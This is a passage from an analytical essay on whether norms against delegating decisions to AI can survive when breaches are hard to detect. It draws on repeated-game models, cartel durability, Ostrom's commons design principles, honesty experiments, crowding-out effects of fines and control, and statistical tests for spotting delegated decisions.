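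If officials publish figures on AI use in a form that protects each firm's or employee's privacy, the figures will deter very little. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed this using differential privacy, a standard from computer science. It limits how much any one person's conduct can change the probability of any published result, to a factor of about 1+ε plus a small allowance γ. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, no player can then resist a temptation larger than

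δ/(1−δ) × (ε+γ)

With δ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and no allowance, that is 0.09, or 9% of the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. Pai and colleagues showed that ordinary noise provides the protection in many large groups without anyone adding it deliberately, because one person barely affects the total. Their result concerns people who respond only to the protected figures, so an inspector with access to the raw records could still punish an individual firm.

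### How much a community can resist

Better attribution lets a group resist a larger temptation, but the size of the temptation also varies. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) examines how much that size matters in a community where people keep meeting new partners. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1 and their venture usually succeeds, but sometimes fails through bad luck. If either defects, the venture always fails, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + g. People can see a new partner's record of successes and failures, but not what caused them.

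Under the best strategy found, a failure sometimes turns a cooperator into a permanent defector. Others then defect against that person, which puts failures on their own records and may turn them into defectors too. This spreads punishment to people who have had no bad luck of their own. In a fixed pair, by contrast, players suffer only from their own failures.

Their formulas give the following average payoffs for players with a long enough future, when ventures succeed eight times in nine if both players cooperate. A payoff of 1 is what players would get if everyone always cooperated.

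| Gain from defecting, g | Large community | Fixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.93 |

Cooperation in the community declines as the gain rises, then becomes impossible once the gain reaches about half the value of cooperating. The same increase barely affects cooperation in fixed pairs. A norm among thousands of loosely connected professionals may therefore seem to be working until shortly before it fails.

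The result assumes that two partners always cooperate when both would do better by it. Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that if partners can fail to do so, a community can sometimes match a fixed pair. Letting people refuse to deal with a suspect also helps, as long as refusing doesn't count against their own record. With a gain of 0.48, the community's payoff would rise from 0.68 to about 0.88. Refusing to deal with a suspect resembles excluding the actor who set off an alarm, because the punishment no longer reaches anyone else.

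Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are relatively good at supporting dealings with small stakes. But their model requires the gain from defecting to be small compared with the benefit of cooperation, and raising the stakes could increase both equally. They say they know of no direct evidence that the gain rises faster. So their conclusion is not enough to infer that norms against AI delegation are weakest for the most important decisions.

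### How long cartels last

Cartels are a useful test because they need restraint from members who all gain by cheating, and courts have documented many of them. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) analysed 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. It distinguished cartels that the authorities broke up from those that died a "natural death" through cheating, quarrels or new competitors. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* reports that the cartels in that sample lasted eight years on average. That is a long time for an illegal agreement among rivals, though the sample omits cartels that no authority caught, which may have lasted longer or shorter.

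In theory, cartels with more members should collapse sooner. If n equal firms split the profit, each gets 1/n of it, but a firm that undercuts the others gains about as much whatever n is. Having more firms also makes cheating harder to distinguish from weak demand. But in summarising their findings, Levenstein and Suslow stress how a cartel was organised and whether a member was close to bankruptcy, not how many members it had.

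The number of members may be a poor predictor of how long known cartels last, even if restraint is harder in larger groups. Two or three firms can often keep prices high without a formal agreement, which leaves courts with no agreement to find. The small groups that find restraint easiest would then be missing from the data. Large groups that do form a cartel may also organise it more carefully, as the maple syrup producers did.

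About a third of the cartels had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up on their own. Levenstein and Suslow write, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." The first finding fits the theory well, because compensation moves money between members instead of destroying it in a price war. The second is harder to interpret, because retaliation may break up cartels, or failing cartels may have more cheats to retaliate against. Some of the apparent breakups may also be price wars of the kind Green and Porter describe, which look the same from outside.

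*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reported that price wars often result from bargaining problems, not only from cheating. A norm could fail in the same way if its members all comply but can't agree on what it should require as the software changes.

The evidence on patience is mixed. In the international sample, having a member near bankruptcy made a cartel more likely to collapse, but changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels. However, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of over 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. The evidence for outside enforcement is stronger. International cartels became significantly more likely to end, from any cause, after 1995, when authorities began to pursue them harder.

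The evidence from cartels is less clear on the size of the gain. A firm that can win a very large customer with a secret discount has more to gain from cheating, so large customers should destabilise a cartel. But some large customers prefer the cartel to survive. In a Dutch cartel for bitumen, which is used to surface roads, the five largest customers conspired with the producers to keep discounts low for those customers' smaller competitors.

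### AI delegation against the three conditions

Many organisations might delegate decisions to AI, but only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the most capable models. If the norm applied to suppliers, there would therefore be fewer companies to watch, and the suppliers might be able to monitor their customers. But a supplier earns more when customers delegate more, and it can't see whether a doctor read the file before approving the model's answer.

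The number of organisations that deploy AI matters mainly if they have to police one another. An inspector who has one insurer's sign-off times doesn't need to know how many other insurers there are. But the inspector's budget limits how many organisations can be checked. A regulator that can carry out 100 inspections a year can cover all of 100 insurers, but only 1% of 10,000 employers. To deter the employers equally well, it would need a penalty a hundred times as large, or some way of choosing which employers to inspect.

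Attributing a breach is often easier than detecting it. A refusal letter carries the insurer's name, and a conference knows who submitted each review. If someone shows that software settled a particular decision, it is usually clear which organisation to hold responsible. Industry totals lack this advantage because they don't identify which companies broke the norm. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of corporate decisions made by AI, which might help a government notice that human control is eroding. But tracking it would not deter any one company among thousands, since no company can change the share noticeably.

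The gain from delegating, g, is the hardest of the three to measure. Surveys of whether companies use AI and whether their profits have risen don't measure it, because companies can adopt AI for work that no norm reserves for people. The temptation to delegate also depends on what an actor gains while the others hold back, which a survey can't isolate when many companies are adopting the same tools.

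If every insurer cuts the cost of reviewing claims, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. The first insurer to make the cut would still have gained a great deal. Companies also act on the profit they expect, which may be larger than what they have seen so far.

An average also hides how much the gain from delegation varies between decisions. Cigna expected to save millions a year on a single nerve test, while a company that lets software choose its office furniture would save almost nothing. As models improve and get cheaper, the gain will probably rise for some decisions long before others. A norm that covers both kinds will then come under pressure first where the gain is largest, even if surveys of whole companies show little return.

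## Monitoring and graduated sanctions in shared resources

The models took the chance of detecting a breach as given. People who share water, forests or fisheries have often designed their rules so that breaches are easy to see, without paying for many inspectors.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, studied common-pool resources, such as canals and pastures, which many people use and where whatever one person takes is gone for the rest. Many scholars had assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless the state or a private owner took control. Ostrom described communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had looked after theirs for generations. Their rules differed a great deal, but she found eight features behind them, which she called design principles:

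1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, including what each user has to contribute in labour, materials or money.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its context, and they usually start small.
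6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, users organise in layers, for example by side channel, canal and river.

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary. She chose these communities because they had lasted, though she also compared them with others that had failed. The fourth and fifth principles matter most here because they concern how a group learns about breaches and how it responds.

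### The farmer waiting for water

In Valencia, farmers along a channel irrigate in a fixed order, generally from the head of the channel to its tail. When the water arrives, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next rotation.

A farmer whose turn to take water is approaching works in the fields near the canal, where he can easily watch the farmers ahead of him. He would like to start early, and the farmer before him would like to finish late, but each prevents the other from cheating by being there. Monitoring takes almost no extra effort, because both have come for the water anyway.

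The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals. An official called the syndic supervises the ditch-riders and can lose his job if he handles the water unfairly. A farmer can take a complaint against any of them to a water court, which meets every week in front of many other farmers.

Castellón, which had a very similar system, recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and the accuser kept a third of the fine. About 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, and Ostrom estimated that they took fewer than 1% of these chances. She acknowledged that the guards had missed some thefts, but thought that even four times the recorded rate would be remarkably low.

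The estimate depends on how many thefts the guards missed. If they had caught only one in fifty, 200 fines would imply 10,000 thefts, or 40% of the opportunities. Ostrom's low figure is believable mainly because so many people stood beside the canal and had a reason to watch. The same number of recorded breaches would be much weaker evidence of compliance in an office where nobody can see what colleagues do.

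In *Successfully Governing the Commons*, Trawick (2001) found similar transparency in a village in the Peruvian Andes. The farmers irrigate one section of land at a time, so anyone who waters elsewhere stands out. Trawick argued that this transparency, together with equal treatment, gives people a strong incentive to obey the rules.

Scholars dispute how far the Spanish farmers governed themselves. According to Garrido (2011), Ostrom relied on works that defended the irrigation communities' democratic character or held that the farmers could change the rules, and most Spanish experts disagree with those views. This weakens Valencia as an example of the third principle, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that a farmer waiting for water can see the farmer whose turn comes before his.

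### Why a small first penalty can work

The fines in Castellón could legally be high, but the actual ones were low, "a few pennies at the most" according to the historian whom Ostrom quotes. They varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. A small fine and some public embarrassment may be enough to deter stealing when a neighbour sees nearly every theft, because a penalty needs to be many times the gain only when detection is unlikely.

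Mild penalties also suit people who comply as long as most others do. Ostrom called this quasi-voluntary compliance, a term she borrowed from the political scientist Margaret Levi. Levi had used it for taxpayers, who mostly pay without direct coercion but don't want to be the only ones paying. A small fine shows the offender that others are watching and would probably catch anyone else who broke the rule. It also shows everyone who hears about it that the rule still holds. A heavy fine would do the same, but someone who usually complies and broke the rule by mistake or in an emergency may resent it and become less willing to comply. Those who keep breaking the rules face larger penalties, up to expulsion.

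During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka stole wood from the common forest, and almost everyone knew it. The inspectors kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the problem to pass. The thieves took wood only out of desperation, and the forest survived. It would not have survived if the first sign of a breach had ended the norm. But villagers could be strict when one breach could do great harm. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, because even the guards were tempted to break them for water.

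The worked example from the earlier sections shows what leniency costs when detection is poor. Suppose that a group can tell who set off an alarm, and that it warns a member after the first alarm and excludes her only after the second. A member who already has a warning is then in the same position as one whom the group would exclude after a single alarm. With δ = 0.9, q = 0.3 and p = 0.05 as before, her membership is worth 6.90. With a clean record, it is worth

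V₀ = (1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 6.90)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.04

A first alarm therefore costs her only the difference, about 2.14, and a breach makes it 25 percentage points more likely. A member with a clean record can resist a temptation of up to

0.9 × 0.25 × 2.14 ≈ 0.48

compared with 1.55 once she has had a warning. If the temptation is 1, she will breach about three times on average before her first alarm, then comply. In return, members who always comply last 40 periods on average before the group wrongly excludes them, instead of 20.

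If the group detected 95% of breaches, the limit for a member with a clean record would rise from 0.48 to about 1.73, and she would resist the same temptation from the start even though the first penalty is only a warning. Mild first penalties therefore work best where people can see one another, as they could at the canal.

### Field records, trials and experiments

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. For 77 cases, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so each row below covers a different subset of cases.

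| Principle | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

Success was more closely associated with having monitors who answered to the users than with any other principle. In one forest in Nepal, for example, local households paid and supervised the guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much wood. The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker, with seven failures among the 20 communities that had them. Formally adopting them may not be enough. Of three communities in the Indian state of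 Maharashtra that had done so, only the successful one applied them strictly.

These are correlations. Researchers who study a thriving community may also look harder for the features supposed to explain its success. Causation can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 Indian forests, which found that guards were more common where the forest was in worse condition. The researchers thought that villagers hired guards because the forest was in trouble.

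The people in a group may matter as much as its rules. *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld, 2010) studied 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. It used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do, and a survey to measure how much effort members put into monitoring. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and monitoring was one of the main ways these members kept others from overusing the forest. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned people to groups at random. A later study, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, found the best forests in groups that had both formal rules and cooperative values. It used several methods to rule out other explanations, such as differences that existed between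 groups before they adopted their rules.

The best causal evidence from the field concerns monitoring. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports coordinated randomised trials in six countries, which introduced community monitoring of forests or water in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up monitoring and kept it going for the year. On average, it reduced use of the resource and increased users' satisfaction and knowledge, but only modestly. So outsiders can introduce monitoring that works, though the gain is much smaller than the contrast in the table might suggest.

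Laboratory experiments can separate monitoring from punishment, because players can usually see what others take. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, let some groups talk, some pay to fine one another, and some do both. Groups that could only fine gained little once the cost of the fines was deducted, while groups that talked and then chose to use fines did much better. But in a later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, which used a setting designed to be more realistic, letting people punish one another did not raise cooperation or the yield of the resource, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. The agreements helped considerably more, although nobody could enforce them.

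*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) compared graduated penalties, which depended on a player's history of offences, with strict ones. The graduated penalties worked better in the long term. The paper found only partial support for the idea that players cooperate more under penalties they have chosen themselves. Because the experimenters controlled which penalties were available, the experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than the case studies do. But it was a laboratory game, and it doesn't show how such penalties would work where most offences stay hidden.

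### From the canal to the decision desk

If a farmer takes too much water, the next farmer in line gets less. But when a welfare caseworker lets software decide a case, the next applicant in line gets an answer sooner. That applicant has no reason to object and no way of knowing that software was used. The applicant whose case the software decided may have a reason to object, but he sees only the decision letter, not how the decision was made.

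A colleague may have some of the waiting farmer's motive. In an office that judges caseworkers by how many files they clear, someone who reads every file will look slow beside someone who clicks through without reading. She could report the other caseworker, or she could catch up by doing the same.

She would also have trouble proving a violation. A farmer who takes water out of turn has to open a gate at a known place, and others can tell whether it is open. Reading a file looks much the same as staring at it to someone at the next desk, and nobody sees either when people work from home. Software can record how fast someone clears files, but at Cigna those figures went to the company's own doctors, not to the patients, who are in the position of the farmers whose water is at stake.

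Hospitals know which doctors may sign a refusal of treatment, and courts know who their judges are, but the boundary of permitted help from an AI system is much less clear. The farmers in Valencia also had to interpret their rules, such as what counts as waste, but they could look at the same flooded field while they argued.

Watching also paid at Castellón, because the accuser kept a third of the fine. An employee who reports a colleague usually gets nothing and still has to work with that person the next day. Monitoring also shows people how common violations are. The farmers who watched the canal mostly saw others obeying the rules, which gave them a reason to obey too. In an office where half the staff delegate decisions to AI, an employee who watched her colleagues and complied only if they did would lose her reason to comply.

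An organisation could employ inspectors or make random checks instead, but it would then have to pay for monitoring that the farmers got almost free. It would also have trouble knowing which offences deserve a mild response. If it detects 1% of breaches, the first one it catches will on average be a person's hundredth, so a warning meant for an occasional lapse would usually go to someone who delegates regularly. But if it relies on a detector that often accuses innocent people, it would struggle to justify more than a warning for a first alarm.

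The villagers of Yamanaka could also be lenient because the forest was theirs, so any harm from leniency fell on them. If doctors forgive a colleague for signing refusals of treatment without reading them, the harm falls on her patients. A hospital might reasonably warn someone who let an AI system order the office supplies, but even one unread refusal of urgent treatment is more serious, more like a broken dike at Shiwa.

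### Courts, hospitals and small professions

The comparison with the canal works best where people depend on one another's decisions and expect to go on working together, as in a hospital. A doctor who starts a shift takes over the patients of the one who is leaving. If her colleague accepted a machine's diagnosis without examining the patient, she may have to deal with the consequences. She therefore has a reason to ask how he reached it, and she can ask during the handover they already have to do.

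The losing side in a court case provides a similar check, because it has a strong incentive to look for mistakes in the judgment. The judge usually has to explain the decision, and the losing side can often appeal to other judges. Judges who sit together also discuss the case, so one who hasn't read the file may have trouble hiding it.

A small profession, such as the specialists in one branch of surgery, has several of the other features. Its members know one another, need a good reputation for decades and often belong to a body that can warn, suspend or expel them. Ostrom found similar conditions in the long-lived communities she studied, where families farmed the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to farm them too. Members of such a profession could also agree on what counts as delegation before punishing anyone, which seems sensible given how much agreements helped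 in the experiments.

The main difficulty is that these colleagues notice bad decisions, whereas the norm forbids delegated ones. When somebody steals water, the next farmer has less of it, however skilful the theft. But if an AI system's diagnosis is right, the next doctor loses nothing and may never find out that her colleague didn't make it himself. Colleagues would therefore catch people who delegate carelessly to a poor system and miss those who delegate to a good one. This monitoring would become less effective as the systems improve, even if nobody got better at hiding delegation.

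Farmers also can't all take extra water, because the canal holds only so much, whereas all the judges in an overloaded court could save time by letting software draft their conclusions. The judges would then have little reason to watch one another, and any harm would fall on the parties to the cases. A judge who cares about the court's reputation may still object, but that reputation suffers only if the public finds out.

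Asking for reasons helps somewhat, because a doctor who hasn't thought about a case may be unable to explain it at the handover. But he can ask the AI system for an explanation before his colleague arrives.

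## Compliance without detection, and the harm detection can do

In all the arrangements described so far, people hold back because somebody may find out what they did. But many people also follow rules when nobody can find out, and a norm sometimes weakens when people learn of breaches. Both facts count against step 2 of the argument, that restraint lasts only if others are likely enough to detect a breach and punish it.

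### Honesty when nobody can check

Economists use a die-rolling task to measure how honest people are when no one is watching. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for some numbers than for others. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but honest reports from a large group should match the odds of a die, so an excess of profitable numbers shows how much the group lied.

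*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of tasks like this, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Suppose a die pays its number in dollars. Reports would average $3.50 if everyone were honest and $6 if everyone lied as much as possible. Giving up three-quarters of the difference means an average of about $4.13.

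This is strong evidence that people don't need a threat to be honest. Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which behaviour in the task correlates with cheating outside the laboratory. The finding also fits the experiments on repeated games, where some students kept cooperating even though they couldn't see what their partners did. Some peer reviewers also avoid using chatbots just because the rules forbid it.

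Abeler and colleagues conclude that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and want others to see them as honest. The second motive works even when participants roll a die in private, because reporting a six looks suspicious whether or not they rolled it. A refusal letter or a review doesn't look suspicious in this way unless readers can tell that a machine produced it. If they can't, people who mainly want to look honest have little reason not to delegate.

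Delegating may also feel less dishonest than misreporting a die roll. A doctor who clicks "approve" on a batch of refusals without reading the files says nothing false, unless the form requires her to declare that she has read each one. Requiring that declaration might therefore deter some people even if nobody checks it.

### Scruples inside a company

In companies and agencies, one person may choose the software, another set the targets and a third sign the results, so each can believe that someone else is responsible. Whether the organisation breaks the norm then depends on whose agreement it needs. Suppose that three in four managers would refuse to let software settle a reserved decision. If any one of five managers can introduce it, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. If all five must agree, the chance that they are all willing is about 0.1%. Scruples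 can therefore protect a norm well, but only if the people who have them can block the decision. An executive who wants the software can also replace a manager who objects.

Competition adds to the pressure. An insurer that pays doctors to read every file has higher costs than one that doesn't. If the first insurer loses a tenth of its customers to cheaper competitors each year, it has fewer than half left after seven years. Most of its original customers would then have an insurer that delegates, even if nobody at the first company gave up their principles. A welfare agency has no competitors, but it may face pressure from a backlog and a budget based on faster decisions.

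The experiments on honesty are therefore most relevant to a reviewer or judge who handles a case alone, and much less relevant to a system that a company installs once and applies to thousands of cases.

### When people learn how common breaches are

In 1968, the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the preventive effect of ignorance") that norms survive partly because nobody knows how often people break them. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut summarise his idea in *„The Preventive Effect of Ignorance“ on the Compliance with Social Norms*, writing that people underestimate the number of violations and that this mistake keeps the system of norms stable. If every case of tax evasion, fare dodging and adultery came to light, the norms against them might lose their legitimacy and eventually collapse. Enforcement would also become harder,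 because a community can easily punish a few offenders but not half its members.

A field experiment seems to support Popitz. Visitors were taking more than a ton of fossilised wood a month from Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, and the park's signs said so. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that these signs encouraged theft by showing how common it was. Over five weekends, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths, posted one of four signs at the entrance, and counted the missing pieces every two hours. The experiment included 2,655 visitors.

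| Message on the sign | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% |

The first sign led to significantly more theft than the other three combined. But the best test of Popitz's idea compares the first sign with the third, since both describe what other people do, and that difference was not statistically significant. The number of thefts was also small. Visitors stole about 19 of 240 pieces under the first sign and 15 of 300 under the third, and one person may have taken several.

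Every path in the experiment had a sign, so the results can't show that the first message was worse than no sign at all. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* reports an earlier experiment in the same park that included this comparison. A sign, a signed pledge and a uniformed volunteer each reduced the theft rate from 2.1% to about 1.4%. The volunteer, who could see what visitors did, deterred theft about as well as the sign.

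*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) gives better evidence on what happens when people's conduct and their stated values conflict. It used the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. Before the dictators decided, the researchers influenced their expectations of other dictators. When dictators' beliefs about what others did and what others approved of conflicted, their beliefs about what others did predicted their choices. Once the researchers controlled for those beliefs, beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect. If a conference announces that half its reviewers delegate but everyone disapproves, it may therefore persuade more of them to delegate.

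Whether publishing the true rate of delegation does harm depends on what people believed before. In a group of 100 conference reviewers, say 20 will always delegate, 30 never will, and 50 will comply as long as they think that fewer than 15% delegate. If these 50 believe the rate is 10%, only the first 20 delegate. If the conference then publishes the true rate of 20%, the 50 start delegating too, and the total rises to 70. But if the 50 would tolerate a rate of up to 25%, publishing the true rate would change nothing if they believed it was 10%, and would save the norm if they were about to start delegating because of a rumour that 40% do. Ignorance protects a norm only while people underestimate how many break it, and nobody can guarantee that they will. A norm among AI users seems especially exposed to rumour, because everyone knows how easy it is to use a chatbot secretly.

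Popitz's argument is also about what the public knows. A person tempted to break a norm will be deterred only if they expect someone with the power to respond to find out, and this doesn't require publishing the total number of breaches. A regulator can inspect insurers and fine those that break the rule without announcing how many others it suspects. But if the total stays secret, a regulator could hide a norm's failure indefinitely, and it would be harder to tell whether the norm protects anyone.

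### Fines and controls that backfire

Detecting and punishing breaches may also weaken people's own reasons to comply. The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay with them. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals for four weeks. Then six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks. The weekly number of late arrivals per centre, averaged from their data, was:

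| Period | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness about doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini think parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen to them. Before the fine, the contract gave a closing time but no penalty, so a parent who was often late had to worry that the centre might eventually do something serious, such as excluding the child. Others think parents' attitudes changed and they began to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

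Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) got the same result in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, a follow-up with ten centres that recorded each family separately. The increase in lateness was largest among families who had often been late before the fine. But when other researchers described the situation in an online survey, people said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and this effect disappeared when the fine was removed. What people say they would do is not a very good test of what they do, so this failure to replicate doesn't refute the field studies. Still, the field evidence comes from only two small samples, both collected by the same two economists.

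In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested the effect of control in a laboratory. One player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the principal, who received two points for every one given. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so a principal facing one would always earn more by imposing the minimum. With minimums of 5 and 10, however, most agents gave less when controlled, and principals who left them free earned more on average. With a minimum of 20, principals earned about the same on average either way. Most agents who gave less when controlled said they saw control as a sign of distrust.

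This result has replicated only in part. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. It largely confirmed that some people give less when controlled, but the effect was usually too small to make control a significantly worse choice than trust. The same participants objected strongly to control in a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, but reacted much less when real money was at stake. Complaints about monitoring, such as those from peer reviewers about prompts hidden in papers to catch chatbots, may therefore overstate how much monitoring will change behaviour.

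These studies also don't show that people behave worse because they are more likely to be caught. At the day-care centers, the penalty changed, but staff had already been recording the names of late parents, and parents were sure that their lateness would be noticed. In the laboratory, the principal ruled out the lowest payments but didn't watch the agent more closely.

The evidence suggests ways to enforce a norm with less damage. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010), an earlier version of the replication study, reports that the harm disappeared in the original experiment when the rules, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum. Doctors may therefore be less resentful if a law requires every doctor's sign-off times to be checked than if a manager decides to check theirs. A small penalty is also less likely to look like a price if people know, as the farmers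 of Valencia did, that repeated offences bring larger penalties.

### How disapproval leads people to hide

A norm works partly because people disapprove of those who break it, but that disapproval also gives violators a reason to hide what they do. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. Much of that use was probably assistance that no rule forbade, so the figure doesn't measure breaches. But an employer who can't see permitted AI use will also struggle to detect forbidden use.

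Employees have good reason to keep quiet about using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on how people judge those who disclose using AI, including professors, analysts, managers and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted them less than those who disclosed nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They trusted people least when someone else exposed their use of AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025), participants expected others to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI at work, and observers did rate AI users lower.

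Honesty therefore has a certain cost, while hiding has a larger cost that may never come. Let d be the loss from disclosing, e the loss from exposure, r the chance of exposure and h the effort of hiding. Someone who has used AI hides it if

re + h < d

Suppose d is 10, e is 20, r is 10% and h is 12. Disclosing leaves her worse off by 10 and hiding by 2 + 12 = 14, so she discloses. If colleagues come to disapprove twice as strongly, d and e double. Disclosing then leaves her worse off by 20 and hiding by 4 + 12 = 16, so she hides the same conduct she would have disclosed before.

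It may also have persuaded some of her colleagues to stop delegating. But admissions fall whether people stop delegating or start hiding it, so an observer who counts them can't tell how much of the fall is due to each. This is a particular problem for a norm against AI delegation, because its enforcers would be most likely to think it was working just as compliance became harder to check.

Organisations can weaken this effect by reducing the penalty for honesty or making exposure more likely. If a hospital clearly tells doctors that they may use AI to summarise a file but not to decide on treatment, those who only want a summary have less to hide. Clear permission is unlikely to remove the penalty, however, since participants in Schilke and Reimann's experiments distrusted people who disclosed using AI even when disclosure was compulsory. In the example, she would disclose again only if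 the chance of exposure rose above 20%. An organisation that wants to know who delegates therefore needs independent records as well as admissions.

### The premise in a weaker form

Personal scruples fit easily into the earlier condition for an outside penalty. Let m be the gain that an actor would give up for her own reasons, even if nobody could catch her. She complies if

g ≤ m + (q−p)L

If detection is useless, so that q equals p, she still complies as long as the temptation is no greater than m. Monitoring helps if it adds more to (q−p)L than it takes from m. Suppose an employee could save an hour worth $30 to her by delegating, but her scruples are worth $40. She complies. Her employer then installs a poor detector that makes a $200 penalty only 5 percentage points more likely if she delegates, which adds $10. If she feels distrusted and her scruples shrink to $15, the total falls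 to $25 and she starts to delegate. A better detector that adds 25 percentage points would bring the total to $65, and she would comply again, but mainly because of the penalty. Weak monitoring can therefore be worse than none, even if strong monitoring works.

Step 2 should then say that when actors would gain more by delegating than they would give up for their own reasons, they will keep following the norm only if breaking it makes a large enough loss sufficiently more likely. This is weaker than the original premise, because it allows a norm to survive unwatched among people who have little to gain or who care a lot about it. It still applies to an insurer that expects to save millions, unless people with scruples can block the decision. It will also apply to more individuals as AI improves, because an employee who wouldn't break the rule to save an hour may break it to save a week.

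## Whether decisions themselves reveal that a machine made them

Step 3 of the argument was that AI delegation is hard to detect. People who want to check usually see only the decisions, such as refusal letters or a judge's published rulings, so detection depends largely on what they can infer from those.

Suppose that a caseworker who studied every file would agree with her agency's software in 95% of cases. In those cases, she sends the same letter whether she studies the file or simply accepts the software's answer, so the letter doesn't show how she decided. Only a long series of decisions can reveal whether she studies the files. If she never departs from the software, an observer needs 90 decisions before the chance that a caseworker who studied every file would agree every time falls below 1%. If the agreement rate is 99% instead of 95%, the observer needs 459. Detection therefore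 gets harder as the software's answers get closer to those of a careful person.

The observer also needs all the files and a copy of the software to work out what the software recommended. A caseworker who delegates can defeat the test by rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random.

### Speed, uniformity and sudden changes

Speed reveals delegation when nobody could have read the file in the time taken, as with Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, but that figure came from internal records. An outsider can at best roughly estimate the time spent per decision. If an agency has 20 caseworkers who each work 140 hours a month, and it issues 10,000 decisions a month, they spend an average of about 17 minutes on each. That is suspicious if a file takes an hour to read, but not if most cases are simple or the rules let software summarise the files. An agency can also hide its speed by waiting a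 few days to send decision letters.

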